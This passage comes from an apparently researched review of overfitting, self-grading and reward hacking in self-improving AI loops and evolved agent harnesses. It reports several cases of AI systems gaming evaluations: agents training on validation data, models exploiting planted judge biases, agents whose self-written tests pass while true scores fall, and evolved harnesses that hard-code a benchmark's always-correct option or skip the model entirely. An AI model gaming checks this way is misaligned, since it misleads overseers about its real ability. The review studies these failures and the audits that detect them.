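| Training an image generator (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
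| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

The total was still 38 out of 41 with 64 tokens. The explorer's validation scores also stayed close to its held-out scores on all eight tasks, so there was little overfitting to detect.

However, the 5% criterion is loose, allowing a loss of 4.7 points at 94% accuracy. On SST-2, even an empty prompt would probably have passed, because reproducers given one averaged 91.1% on held-out data, while another search on the same task ended at 94.3% on validation data. The gene-expression task is more informative, because empty prompts averaged 61.8% there and a comparable search ended at 74.9%. Every 32-token prompt passed on that task, so the information in the prompt must have produced much of the improvement.

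A separate experiment on WikiText-103 shortened the prompt step by step from 64 tokens to 4. The explorer had developed a 12-layer language model with about 30 non-default settings, and five reproducers attempted each version of the prompt. Performance on held-out text stayed steady down to 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, where the prompt no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the network's design. Sixteen tokens can't spell out 30 settings, but they suffice because the reproducer already knows what the abbreviations mean and can fill in sensible values for the rest.

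The formal guarantee for these prompts is much weaker than the experimental result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 examples is about 20 points, because the formula counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. It also applies only to the reproducer's model, so a close match with the explorer's score suggests that the explorer's score is sound but does not prove it.

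### One bit of feedback per attempt

The other way to keep the message short is to tell the explorer less. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, introduced this idea for competition leaderboards, where repeated submissions can inflate the public scores. Their method publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the method has a weakness that can lead to severe overfitting on small test sets.

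After each attempt in Bertran and colleagues' version, the explorer learns only whether the new model beat the best one so far, not its score. They allowed at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so by the seventh improvement there are C(49,6), or 13,983,816, possible histories. With 5,000 examples and the 5% failure rate divided equally among the seven improvements, the bound widens from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the last.

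Unlike the guarantee for prompts, this one covers the explorer's own models. A sharper inequality for pass/fail scores roughly halves the margin of error when accuracy is high. Across the five classification tasks, the margins ran from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the measured gaps between validation and held-out scores ranged from 0 to 1.9 points. Some margins were narrow enough to certify that later models were truly better than earlier ones.

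On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat explorers that saw full scores, over three runs of each kind. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the useful changes were large enough to detect without exact scores. A search for many small improvements might need more precise feedback, which would also give it more chances to fit noise.

### When the agents were told to exploit the validation set

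Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting to check that the compression test can fail. They told the explorer that its sole objective was to maximise the validation score and gave it the validation examples themselves. On five tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, and on two they added wrong labels.

On every task, the agents found the obvious exploit of training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers, this time with 128-token prompts, failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints. They also failed at 6 of the other 64, so the reproduction test had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

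This overfitting was easy to catch because the model's score depended on validation examples it had trained on, and the reproducer did not have them. The invented proposer that combined nine lucky tweaks out of 135 would be much harder to catch. About 45 bits are enough to name the nine tweaks, and a reproducer that applied them would get the same lucky score on the same tasks. With C(135,9) possible combinations and 2,000 tasks, the bound permits an error of up to 9.3 points, which covers the false gain of just over 7 points in that example. A short description therefore limits how much luck can inflate a score, but fresh tasks are needed to measure how much of a particular gain is luck.

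Explorers that saw only scores did not noticeably overfit, while explorers that could open the validation set did. On three tasks, the two conditions differed only in the aggressive instructions and the access to examples, so overfitting did not require a small or noisy validation set. An agent loop that shows its proposer full records of failed tasks is closer to the condition with access to examples.

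### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a similar loop in March 2026 to find ways to train a small language model faster. In his system, autoresearch, an agent edits the training code, trains the model for a fixed time (typically five minutes) and keeps the edit if the loss on validation text falls. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of roughly 3%.

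The search used a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, his project for training small models, records the training time needed to beat GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a collection of 22 evaluations. The changes cut that time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Five repeated runs averaged 0.269 on the evaluations, above the 0.2565 needed. Their validation loss was practically the same as the previous record's, although they used about 8% less training data.

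This is good evidence that the changes as a whole were not fitted to the 12-layer model. The evidence for each separate change is weaker. VentureBeat reports that all of the roughly 20 improvements carried over to larger models, but the record measures only their combined effect, so a few useless edits among them would be hard to detect.

Karpathy's shorter runs did contain such edits. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, noticed that the last improvement in a published plot came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed sets the random choices made during training, and a new one can lower the loss of a single run without improving the method. In a GitHub discussion of a later run, a commenter quotes Karpathy as saying that seed 137 "didn't help here" and that a change to the warm-up at the start of training "did NOT reproduce".

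Another commenter objected that the early improvements were nearly all changes to numerical settings, which ordinary tuning software could also find. Karpathy replied on Hacker News (2026) that a second round had cut the time further, to 1.65 hours, partly through new network components. He had told the agent to look for ideas in another project that trains small models. Because those ideas came from outside the loop, the agent needed the validation text only to check which of them worked, which takes far less information than working them out from scratch.

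### What a short description can still hide

The change of seed takes only a few tokens to describe, yet it is a quirk of one training setup. A quirk of a benchmark can be just as short to describe. On the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, a one-line shortcut can raise an agent's score, and it would also help a reproducer given that line. The bound does not rule this out because, like REUSE's guarantee, it covers only the benchmark's own distribution of tasks. Recht and colleagues' evidence has a similar limit, since they copied the original procedures for collecting images as closely as they could. Their new tests could expose models fitted to particular images, but not models that rely on patterns common to both collections.

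The bound also requires that the reproducer learn about the validation examples only through the message, but a language model may already have seen a public dataset in training. Bertran and colleagues reply that reproducers did badly with very short or empty prompts, and that the explorers improved gradually rather than starting with their best model. This makes it unlikely that the models remembered the best solution, but they may still have had partial knowledge, such as a tendency to choose settings that other people had tuned on the same test. The gene-expression task suffers least from this problem, because a program generated its data, and it is also the task where short prompts most clearly beat empty ones. A stronger check would use data collected after the model's training ended, as Bertran and colleagues propose.

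The size of the test set also limits how far these results apply to agents. The smallest validation set in the ordinary condition had 5,000 examples. With 60 tasks, the bound is 17.5 points for a single system fixed in advance and 38 points for a recipe chosen from a list of a million. The ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if all 10,000 systems had been fixed in advance, the bound would allow errors of about 25 points. A short description therefore offers little protection when the test is this small, although the actual errors may have been smaller.

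## What happens when the system supplies its own grades

A model that grades its own work is prone to errors that adding more tasks can't average out, because whatever caused a wrong answer can also cause the model to grade it as correct.

### Why more tasks do not correct a biased grader

Suppose a judge passes every correct answer and also 20% of the wrong ones. A system that answers half of all questions correctly then scores 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60%. A new version answers only 45% correctly but writes more confidently, so the judge passes 60% of its wrong answers. It scores 45 + 0.6 × 55 = 78%, which is 18 points higher even though its true performance is 5 points lower. With a few dozen tasks, chance might occasionally keep the worse version from scoring higher, but with a million tasks the loop would promote it practically every time.

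Errors that affect both versions equally do less damage. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, ρ⁺ the chance that the grader passes a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the chance that it fails a correct one. The expected score is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) call the factor in brackets J in *Checking the Checkers*, their review of 58 studies of training on automatic grades. If both versions face the same error rates and J is positive, the better version still has the higher expected score. A J of 0.7 turns a real gain of 10 points into a measured gain of 7, which is easier to detect with more tasks. In the example of the confident version, ρ⁺ rose from 20% to 60%, so the worse version scored higher.

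Training experiments in the review show that a consistent flaw in the grader can do more damage than random errors. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. In another, the grader's only flaw was that it rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of its arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. Random errors are not always harmless, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

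### The generation-verification gap

A model can still learn from its own verdicts if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the benefit the generation-verification gap. A generator f writes many answers to each question, a verifier g scores them, and a filter discards the low-scoring answers or gives them less weight. The gap is the change in true performance,

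gap(f, g) = V(f filtered by g) − V(f),

where V is again the average true score over all tasks. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The definition leaves out any retraining on the filtered answers, so it measures only what the verdicts are worth.

For a pass/fail filter, the gap is easy to work out. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The gap on that question is

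p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, filtering raises accuracy from 50% to about 67%. The sign of the gap depends only on a − b, which equals J. The gap is zero if the model accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, and negative if it accepts wrong ones more often. It is also zero when p is 0 or 1, because filtering can't change accuracy when the answers are all wrong or all right.

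Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from several families of models. With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models had no positive gap on school and competition mathematics, although they answered some questions correctly. Recognising a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it, so the gap on trivia questions was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% of them correctly.

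Checking a finished Sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in, so Sudoku should be ideal for self-grading. On 4 × 4 puzzles, filtering answers by the model's own grades raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing. Even when checking is easy in principle, the model must be able to carry it out.

The gap also shrank to almost zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers. The rate was similar for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Single answers became more accurate, but a large batch of answers became less likely to contain a correct one, so the models had probably lost some rare correct solutions. Two models also gained more in the first round than the gap predicted, because they had learned to put their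 answers in the required format, which raised their scores without improving their mathematics.

### Training on majority votes

A model can also grade its answers by how often they agree. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), use this for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training uses 32 of the answers, making those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The updated model then writes the next set of answers, so the labels can change during training. The questions come from the test itself, but the method never uses the correct answers.

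Two invented questions show the effect of rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. On question 1, 60% of the samples give the right answer. On question 2, 50% give the same wrong answer, 30% give the right one, and the rest give various other wrong answers. If the model trains on each question separately until every sample matches the most common answer, its accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on question 1 and falls from 30% to 0% on question 2.

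| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the vote, before | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Accuracy, before | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Agreement with the vote, after | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy, after | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The model's own score rises by 45 points, but its accuracy rises by only 5. If there were two questions like question 2 for every one like question 1, accuracy would fall from 40% to 33%. Taking more samples does not help, because the wrong answer wins the vote on question 2 about 96% of the time with 64 samples and practically always with 1,000.

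The published gains are much larger than this example suggests. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On the mathematics benchmarks, the trained model's answers were, on average, more accurate than the original model's majority vote. The two-question account can't explain this result, because it limits the trained model's accuracy to that of the first vote.

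Zuo and colleagues partly attribute the success to the difference between labels and rewards. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong label and therefore correctly received a reward of 0. On question 2, by contrast, only the scattered fifth of the answers would receive the right reward. But accurate rewards can't fully explain the success, because whenever the vote is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

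*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. A training step adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to one shared set of weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the answers to it. If wrong votes push the weights in unrelated directions, the errors largely cancel, however common they are. Their combined push grows only with the square root of their number, while the push that the questions share grows in full proportion. For 256 contributions of equal size, the unrelated pushes add up to about 16 times a single push, and the shared ones to 256 times.

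Their measurements support this. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the update as a whole favoured correct answers on 82% of them. On another model, randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels did not change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by one rule for all questions, which penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones, destroyed that direction. The result of 0% on question 2 therefore applies to a model that trains on that question alone, or on many questions with the same kind of error. Training on correct labels still ended with more accurate votes on held-out problems than training on voted labels.

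### Rise and collapse

Longer training on votes can make accuracy collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 answers per problem. They tested it on three other competition sets. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with correct labels. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, having roughly doubled, at around 75% of the final accuracy reached with correct labels. It then fell sharply while the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped.

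The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns full marks because all 32 answers agree. The collapse goes further than the change on question 2, where the model at least settled on an answer to that question. On Wilson and colleagues' account, a larger batch can't cancel this kind of shared error.

Training on votes did not collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model quickly settled on one answer to each problem, after which all rewards were equal and it had nothing more to learn. In a large training set, there are always more problems on which the model's answers still differ, and Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this pushes the model towards one answer that works for every problem.

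Three changes reduced the damage. One was to stop early, using correct labels for 1% of DAPO (about 174 problems) to find the peak. The peak fell at nearly the same step on every test set. Another was to take all the votes from the original model and keep them fixed, so the model could not change its own labels. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. The last was to train only on the third of problems with the strongest initial agreement, which considerably delayed the collapse.

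*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with other rewards that a model derives from itself, such as its confidence in each word. The paper shows mathematically that such rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps only where the answers it is more confident in are more likely to be correct. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on training settings. Training on small datasets again avoided collapse, even when the model initially preferred a wrong answer to every question.

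Average accuracy can also hide losses before any collapse. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, three models trained on their own grades lost 21.6% of the problems and learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The model becomes more consistent on problems it could often solve, and stops solving others it used to solve occasionally.

### Gains from rewards that contain no information

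Even a real rise in accuracy does not prove that the votes taught the model anything. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| Which answers earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers that matched the original model's majority vote | 27.1 points |
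| Answers that matched a label known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 points |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 points |

Voting (second row) raised accuracy almost as much as correct labels did. But random rewards produced nearly four fifths of the gain from voting, so the information in the votes accounts for perhaps 6 of the 27 points. On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong rewards helped little or made the model worse. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Rewards other than correct labels changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

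Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to the Qwen2.5-Math models' tendency to write Python programs in their reasoning, though they can't run them. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included such a program, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with programs to over 90%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a share of 90% would have raised overall accuracy by about 8 points, and a share of 100% by less than 12. The increase in programs therefore can't account for the whole 21-point gain.

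The rest is disputed. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far one training step can change the model, which can strengthen existing tendencies even if the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the answers are. Memorised test questions are another possible cause. A study cited in Gupta and Joshi's review reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

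The starting score may also be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers with official or standardised results and questioned the reported gains, beginning with those of Shao and colleagues. A better prompt alone might have achieved part of the improvement. Shao and colleagues note that even an irrelevant prompt can considerably raise the initial score of the model they used.

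A newer experiment shows that random rewards can also work by strengthening behaviour that the prompt brings out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The result differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not unique to the Qwen family.

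This matters for majority voting because Zuo and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Shao and colleagues tried test-time reinforcement learning on ten models, it helped the Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. Zuo and colleagues report gains outside that family, such as 15.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, so training settings may matter too. A comparison with random rewards on the same model would show how much the votes contribute.

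### How true performance changes as a proxy score rises

The pattern of rise and fall predates majority-vote training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which ones people prefer. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy. They treated the large model's score as the true reward.

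They measured the distance between the optimised model and the original as d = √KL. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new model's outputs become less typical of the old one. For best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n answers, the gain R in true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α reflects how much the first steps of optimisation raise true reward, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, gave a higher peak in true reward.

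For best-of-n, the divergence is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so the first curve can be calculated directly. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain is 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.00 around n = 150, and falls to 0.81 at n = 10,000. It falls past the peak because the extra search finds more answers with inflated proxy scores than answers that are better.

Later studies found less regular declines. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. In another, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and the model exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. So the damage depends partly on whether the model produces an exploit often enough to learn it, which the distance d does not capture. The measure of true reward can fail too. When one group trained a model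 against judges that reason before they decide, the model's outputs also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true reward.

### Agents that write their own tests

Agents that edit code face a similar problem if they also write the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the agent could rewrite both the program and its tests. A hidden evaluation then measured how well the program played.

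All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than random. Six of those 15 were only slightly worse, scoring the minimum of −21 in Pong, where random play averages −20.7. The hidden evaluation changed how the games responded to commands, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous move. Some programs may therefore have failed because the agent never encountered those conditions, rather than because it wrote lenient tests.

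Some agents found a good program and then overwrote it. In one run of the game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its own tests passed nearly every time. Stricter rules for the tests did not reliably help. Forbidding the agent to weaken its tests, or requiring each program to beat a trivial one, lowered the final score for four of six models.

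Guo and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, adds an audit that the agent can neither read nor edit. The audit runs the old and new programs on separate game instances and rejects the new one if it is clearly worse. The agent sees only whether the new program passed. A comparison on Breakout used four models and gave each method the same number of proposals.

| How the loop decided | Average final score | Average loss from the best score reached |
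|---|---|---|
| Accept every change | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Keep the old version if the agent's own tests reject the new one | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Hidden audit (SEAL) | 15.4 | 0.4 |

Using the agents' own tests to decide whether to keep the old version produced about four fifths of the improvement, so self-written tests are useful despite the paper's title. The audit's advantage was wider in a larger comparison, for example 30.0 against 13.4 for Gemini-3-Flash, but the number of proposals wasn't equal, so part of that advantage could come from extra search.

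There is a theoretical limit to how accurate any gate can be when its only evidence comes from the agent. The chance of rejecting a harmless change plus the chance of accepting a harmful one is at least 1 − TV, where TV (total variation) is the largest difference in any observation's probability between a harmless and a harmful change. If no observation is more than 20 percentage points likelier after one kind of change than after the other, the two error rates add up to at least 80%. An outside audit helps only if it reveals differences that the agent's tests miss, and it can also be wrong. In the longest SEAL run, one change passed the audit by raising the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but it lowered the hidden score from 17.6 to 13.8.

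### When self-grading works better

Self-grading is most promising where a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one, as the largest models could with sudoku. Training can also improve checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practising verification, and needed considerably fewer tokens to solve a problem. He et al. also saw steady improvement without collapse when the reward came from checks that are easier than the task, though they call this evidence preliminary.

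Other repairs keep the vote but monitor or correct it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer to each question is and how often it changes, and intervenes when the correct answer seems about to disappear. This needs no correct labels, but it can't detect a wrong answer that has led steadily from the start. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds checks by an outside tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

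Even limited outside checking can help a lot. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the model learned from a majority answer only if that answer passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this performed about as well as training on correct labels (35.40 against 35.56 for one model). Another group obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when they chose the problems carefully but not when they chose at random. Even a tool whose approvals were right only 25–39% of the time improved on plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark when its verdicts only adjusted the weight of each vote. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse.

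A grader with an exploitable flaw needs much more frequent correction. In the experiments with planted flaws such as the "python" rule, using a trusted grader at every tenth training step was enough when the flaw only stalled learning. When the flaw caused collapse, the trusted grader was needed at every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

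## Shortcuts, extra computation and reusable changes in evolved agents

Even with a sound outside grader, an evolved agent may score higher because its new harness contains a trick that works on only one benchmark, because it makes more model calls per task, or because it gets better work out of each call. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by running altered versions of the original and evolved harnesses on the search set.

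### Four versions of one harness

The method needs four scores, all from the same model on the same tasks. H₀ is the original harness, and H₁ is the original harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses. H₂ is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled, and H₃ is the evolved harness as the loop left it. With S(H) for the average score, the gain has three parts:

T = S(H₁) − S(H₀)

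G = S(H₂) − S(H₁)

O = S(H₃) − S(H₂)

T is the part of the gain due to test-time scaling, O is the part due to overfitting, and G is the rest. In the sum T + G + O, S(H₁) and S(H₂) cancel, leaving the total gain, S(H₃) − S(H₀).

In one published result, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 13 more tasks with an evolved harness than with the original, out of 48 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The original harness solved 3 more tasks when given the same computation as the evolved one (T = 23% of the gain), and the evolved harness solved 3 fewer with its shortcut disabled (O = 23%). The other 7 tasks are G, or 54% of the gain. The published percentages correspond to whole tasks.

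A language-model agent prepares the two altered versions, and a person reviews its choices. For H₁, the agent compares how many calls or tokens each harness uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many calls, for example, the original gets ten attempts per task, and a majority vote or another suitable rule combines them. For H₂, the agent reads the evolved code and prompts and looks for direct shortcuts, such as constant answers, lookup tables and code that bypasses the model. It also looks for rules fitted to how the benchmark builds its tasks. It then makes the smallest edit that disables each one.

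### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of search method, benchmark and executor. The three search methods were Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness's code; SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions; and AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), which edits prompts, tools, skills and memory. The 11 executors ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.8. The gain on the search set was statistically significant in 21 combinations. Across these, O averaged 54% of the gain and T 14%, leaving 32% for G. Averaging the published percentages for each benchmark shows that this split varies between benchmarks.

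| Benchmark | Settings | O | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (chores in a simulated home) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (sets of varied, creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The overall averages therefore depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings and nearly all the overfitting. If each benchmark counted equally, O would be 44%, T 22% and G 34%.

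CREATE gives a higher score for a larger pool of good and varied answers, so extra model calls raise the score directly. The harness that Meta-Harness evolved for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 calls per question, and the original harness recovered 49% of the gain when given equal computation. For a larger Qwen model, the original harness with equal computation beat the evolved one. SkillOpt, which can't add calls, found no significant improvement on CREATE.

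### The ALFWorld program that never called its model

In ALFWorld, an agent receives a text description of a room and a chore, such as putting a clean mug in a cabinet, and chooses from a list of actions. With Meta-Harness and Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, the success rate of the 0.8-billion-parameter model rose from 0% to 100% on the 50 search games. But its harness had grown from 66 to 503 lines of code and now chose actions without calling the model.

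The code extracts the object and destination from the description by matching fixed phrases. It then looks up the object in a table of likely places for 47 objects, and visits those places until it finds the object. It goes to the microwave if the chore involves heating, the sink for cleaning, and the fridge for cooling. The harness for the 2-billion-parameter model also made no calls, while harnesses for some of the larger models put similar knowledge into prompts and templates.

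Ding and colleagues used a fairly demanding held-out test, in which 95 of the 120 games involved a room or type of chore missing from the search set. The program still won 93.3% of all 120 games, because the simulator's rules and the wording of the chores were the same as in the search set. Ding and colleagues also suspect that the proposer wrote prior knowledge of this well-known benchmark into the code. The cooling recipe fits that suspicion, since none of the 50 search games involved cooling anything.

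### The LiveMath option that was always right

LiveMath consists of multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions in the search set, one option is that another option is correct but "a stronger result can be proven", and this is the right answer all 21 times. An agent that picked this option whenever it appeared would score at least 60% on the search set without doing any mathematics.

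All three search methods found this shortcut. Meta-Harness wrote code that checks for the phrase and returns the option before calling the model, SkillOpt made the option a default in its instructions, and AHE put a rule in the system prompt. The telltale option also appears in 53 of the 124 test questions, and it is always correct there too. With its Meta-Harness program, the smallest Qwen model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71 (31%), so its combined test score of 60% is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

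*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports a similar result for another method of learning from past attempts. A learned skill raised a Qwen model's LiveMath score from about 35% to between 53% and 58%, depending on the harness. The paper attributes the gain to a reusable but narrow rule for choosing answers, not to a general increase in mathematical ability.

### Changing the format and keeping the tasks

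Both shortcuts passed their held-out tests because the new tasks shared the features the shortcuts exploit. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these benchmark-wide shortcuts, as opposed to task-specific ones, such as recognising a question's identifier and opening a particular document. Held-out tasks expose task-specific shortcuts because new questions have new identifiers. To expose benchmark-wide shortcuts, the researchers change how the benchmark presents its tasks (file locations, field order, the format of search results) but not the questions or answers. They then compare the evolved harness's lead over the original harness before and after the change.

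One of their benchmarks was Syn-Ledger, a synthetic set of tasks with known shortcuts that they could remove completely. With the shortcuts in place, HarnessEvolve, an existing search method, raised accuracy by 11.7 points, from 81.9% to 93.6%. Without them, the gain was only 3.0 points, from 15.2% to 18.3%, which could be chance. The low scores show that the original harness, before any evolution, also relied heavily on the shortcuts.

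When Zhu and colleagues changed the formatting of SWE-bench Pro's bug reports and the order of fields in the tool output, HarnessEvolve's lead fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points. This is weaker evidence because the lead only fell from nine extra successes to four, over 21 tasks with five attempts each. Unlike the method with four harnesses, this test doesn't require anyone to find a shortcut in the code or decide whether it counts as one, but someone must still guess which features of the benchmark the harness might be exploiting.

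### Choosing a harness by its validation score

A common safeguard is to keep the candidate with the best score on a separate validation set. Ding and colleagues tried this in the 16 Meta-Harness settings. The proposer received each candidate's average validation score but no results for individual validation tasks. After the search, they used the test tasks to evaluate the harness with the best search score and the one with the best validation score.

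Choosing by validation score gave a better test result in 10 settings and a worse one in 6. If the two rules were equally good, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. The average improvement was 8.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 8.0 on ALFWorld and 0.8 on LiveMath. The average CREATE score fell slightly.

The LiveMath result occurred because the telltale option also appears in the validation questions, so a candidate that exploits it scores higher on them too, and the rule picks it. On ALFWorld, the validation games covered all six types of chore while the search set covered three, so a harness that handled more types could score higher on them. A validation set can reveal a weakness only if its tasks differ from the search tasks in the relevant way.

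The validation sets were also small, with 18 questions for LiveMath and 24 tasks for SWE-bench Verified. With 24 pass/fail tasks and a success rate near 50%, the typical error of a single score is about 10 points, so the winner's curse can be large. The proposer also saw the average validation score after each round, which made the validation set partly a second search set. If every good candidate contains the same shortcut, choosing among them cannot remove it. Regularised harness search therefore restricts what the proposer may suggest as well as what the loop accepts.

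Validation was more reliable in a larger comparison. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, evolved written skills for three models on up to five benchmarks. An evolved skill beat the original on validation in 11 of 14 settings, and 9 of those 11 skills also did better on test tasks. The gains ranged from 0.5 to 37.7 points. The worst failure was again on LiveMath, where GPT-5.5 gained 5.7 points on the validation questions and lost 6.6 on the test.

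### What the percentages depend on

Whether a mechanism counts as overfitting depends on what the agent is for. A program that wins 93% of new games in the ALFWorld simulator without any model calls would suit someone who only wanted chores done there, and its true performance on that distribution did rise. It counts as overfitting only if the aim is an agent that can cope with unfamiliar homes and instructions. Ding and colleagues expect the program to fail after small changes in wording, which is plausible given how it matches phrases, but this is an inference from the code.

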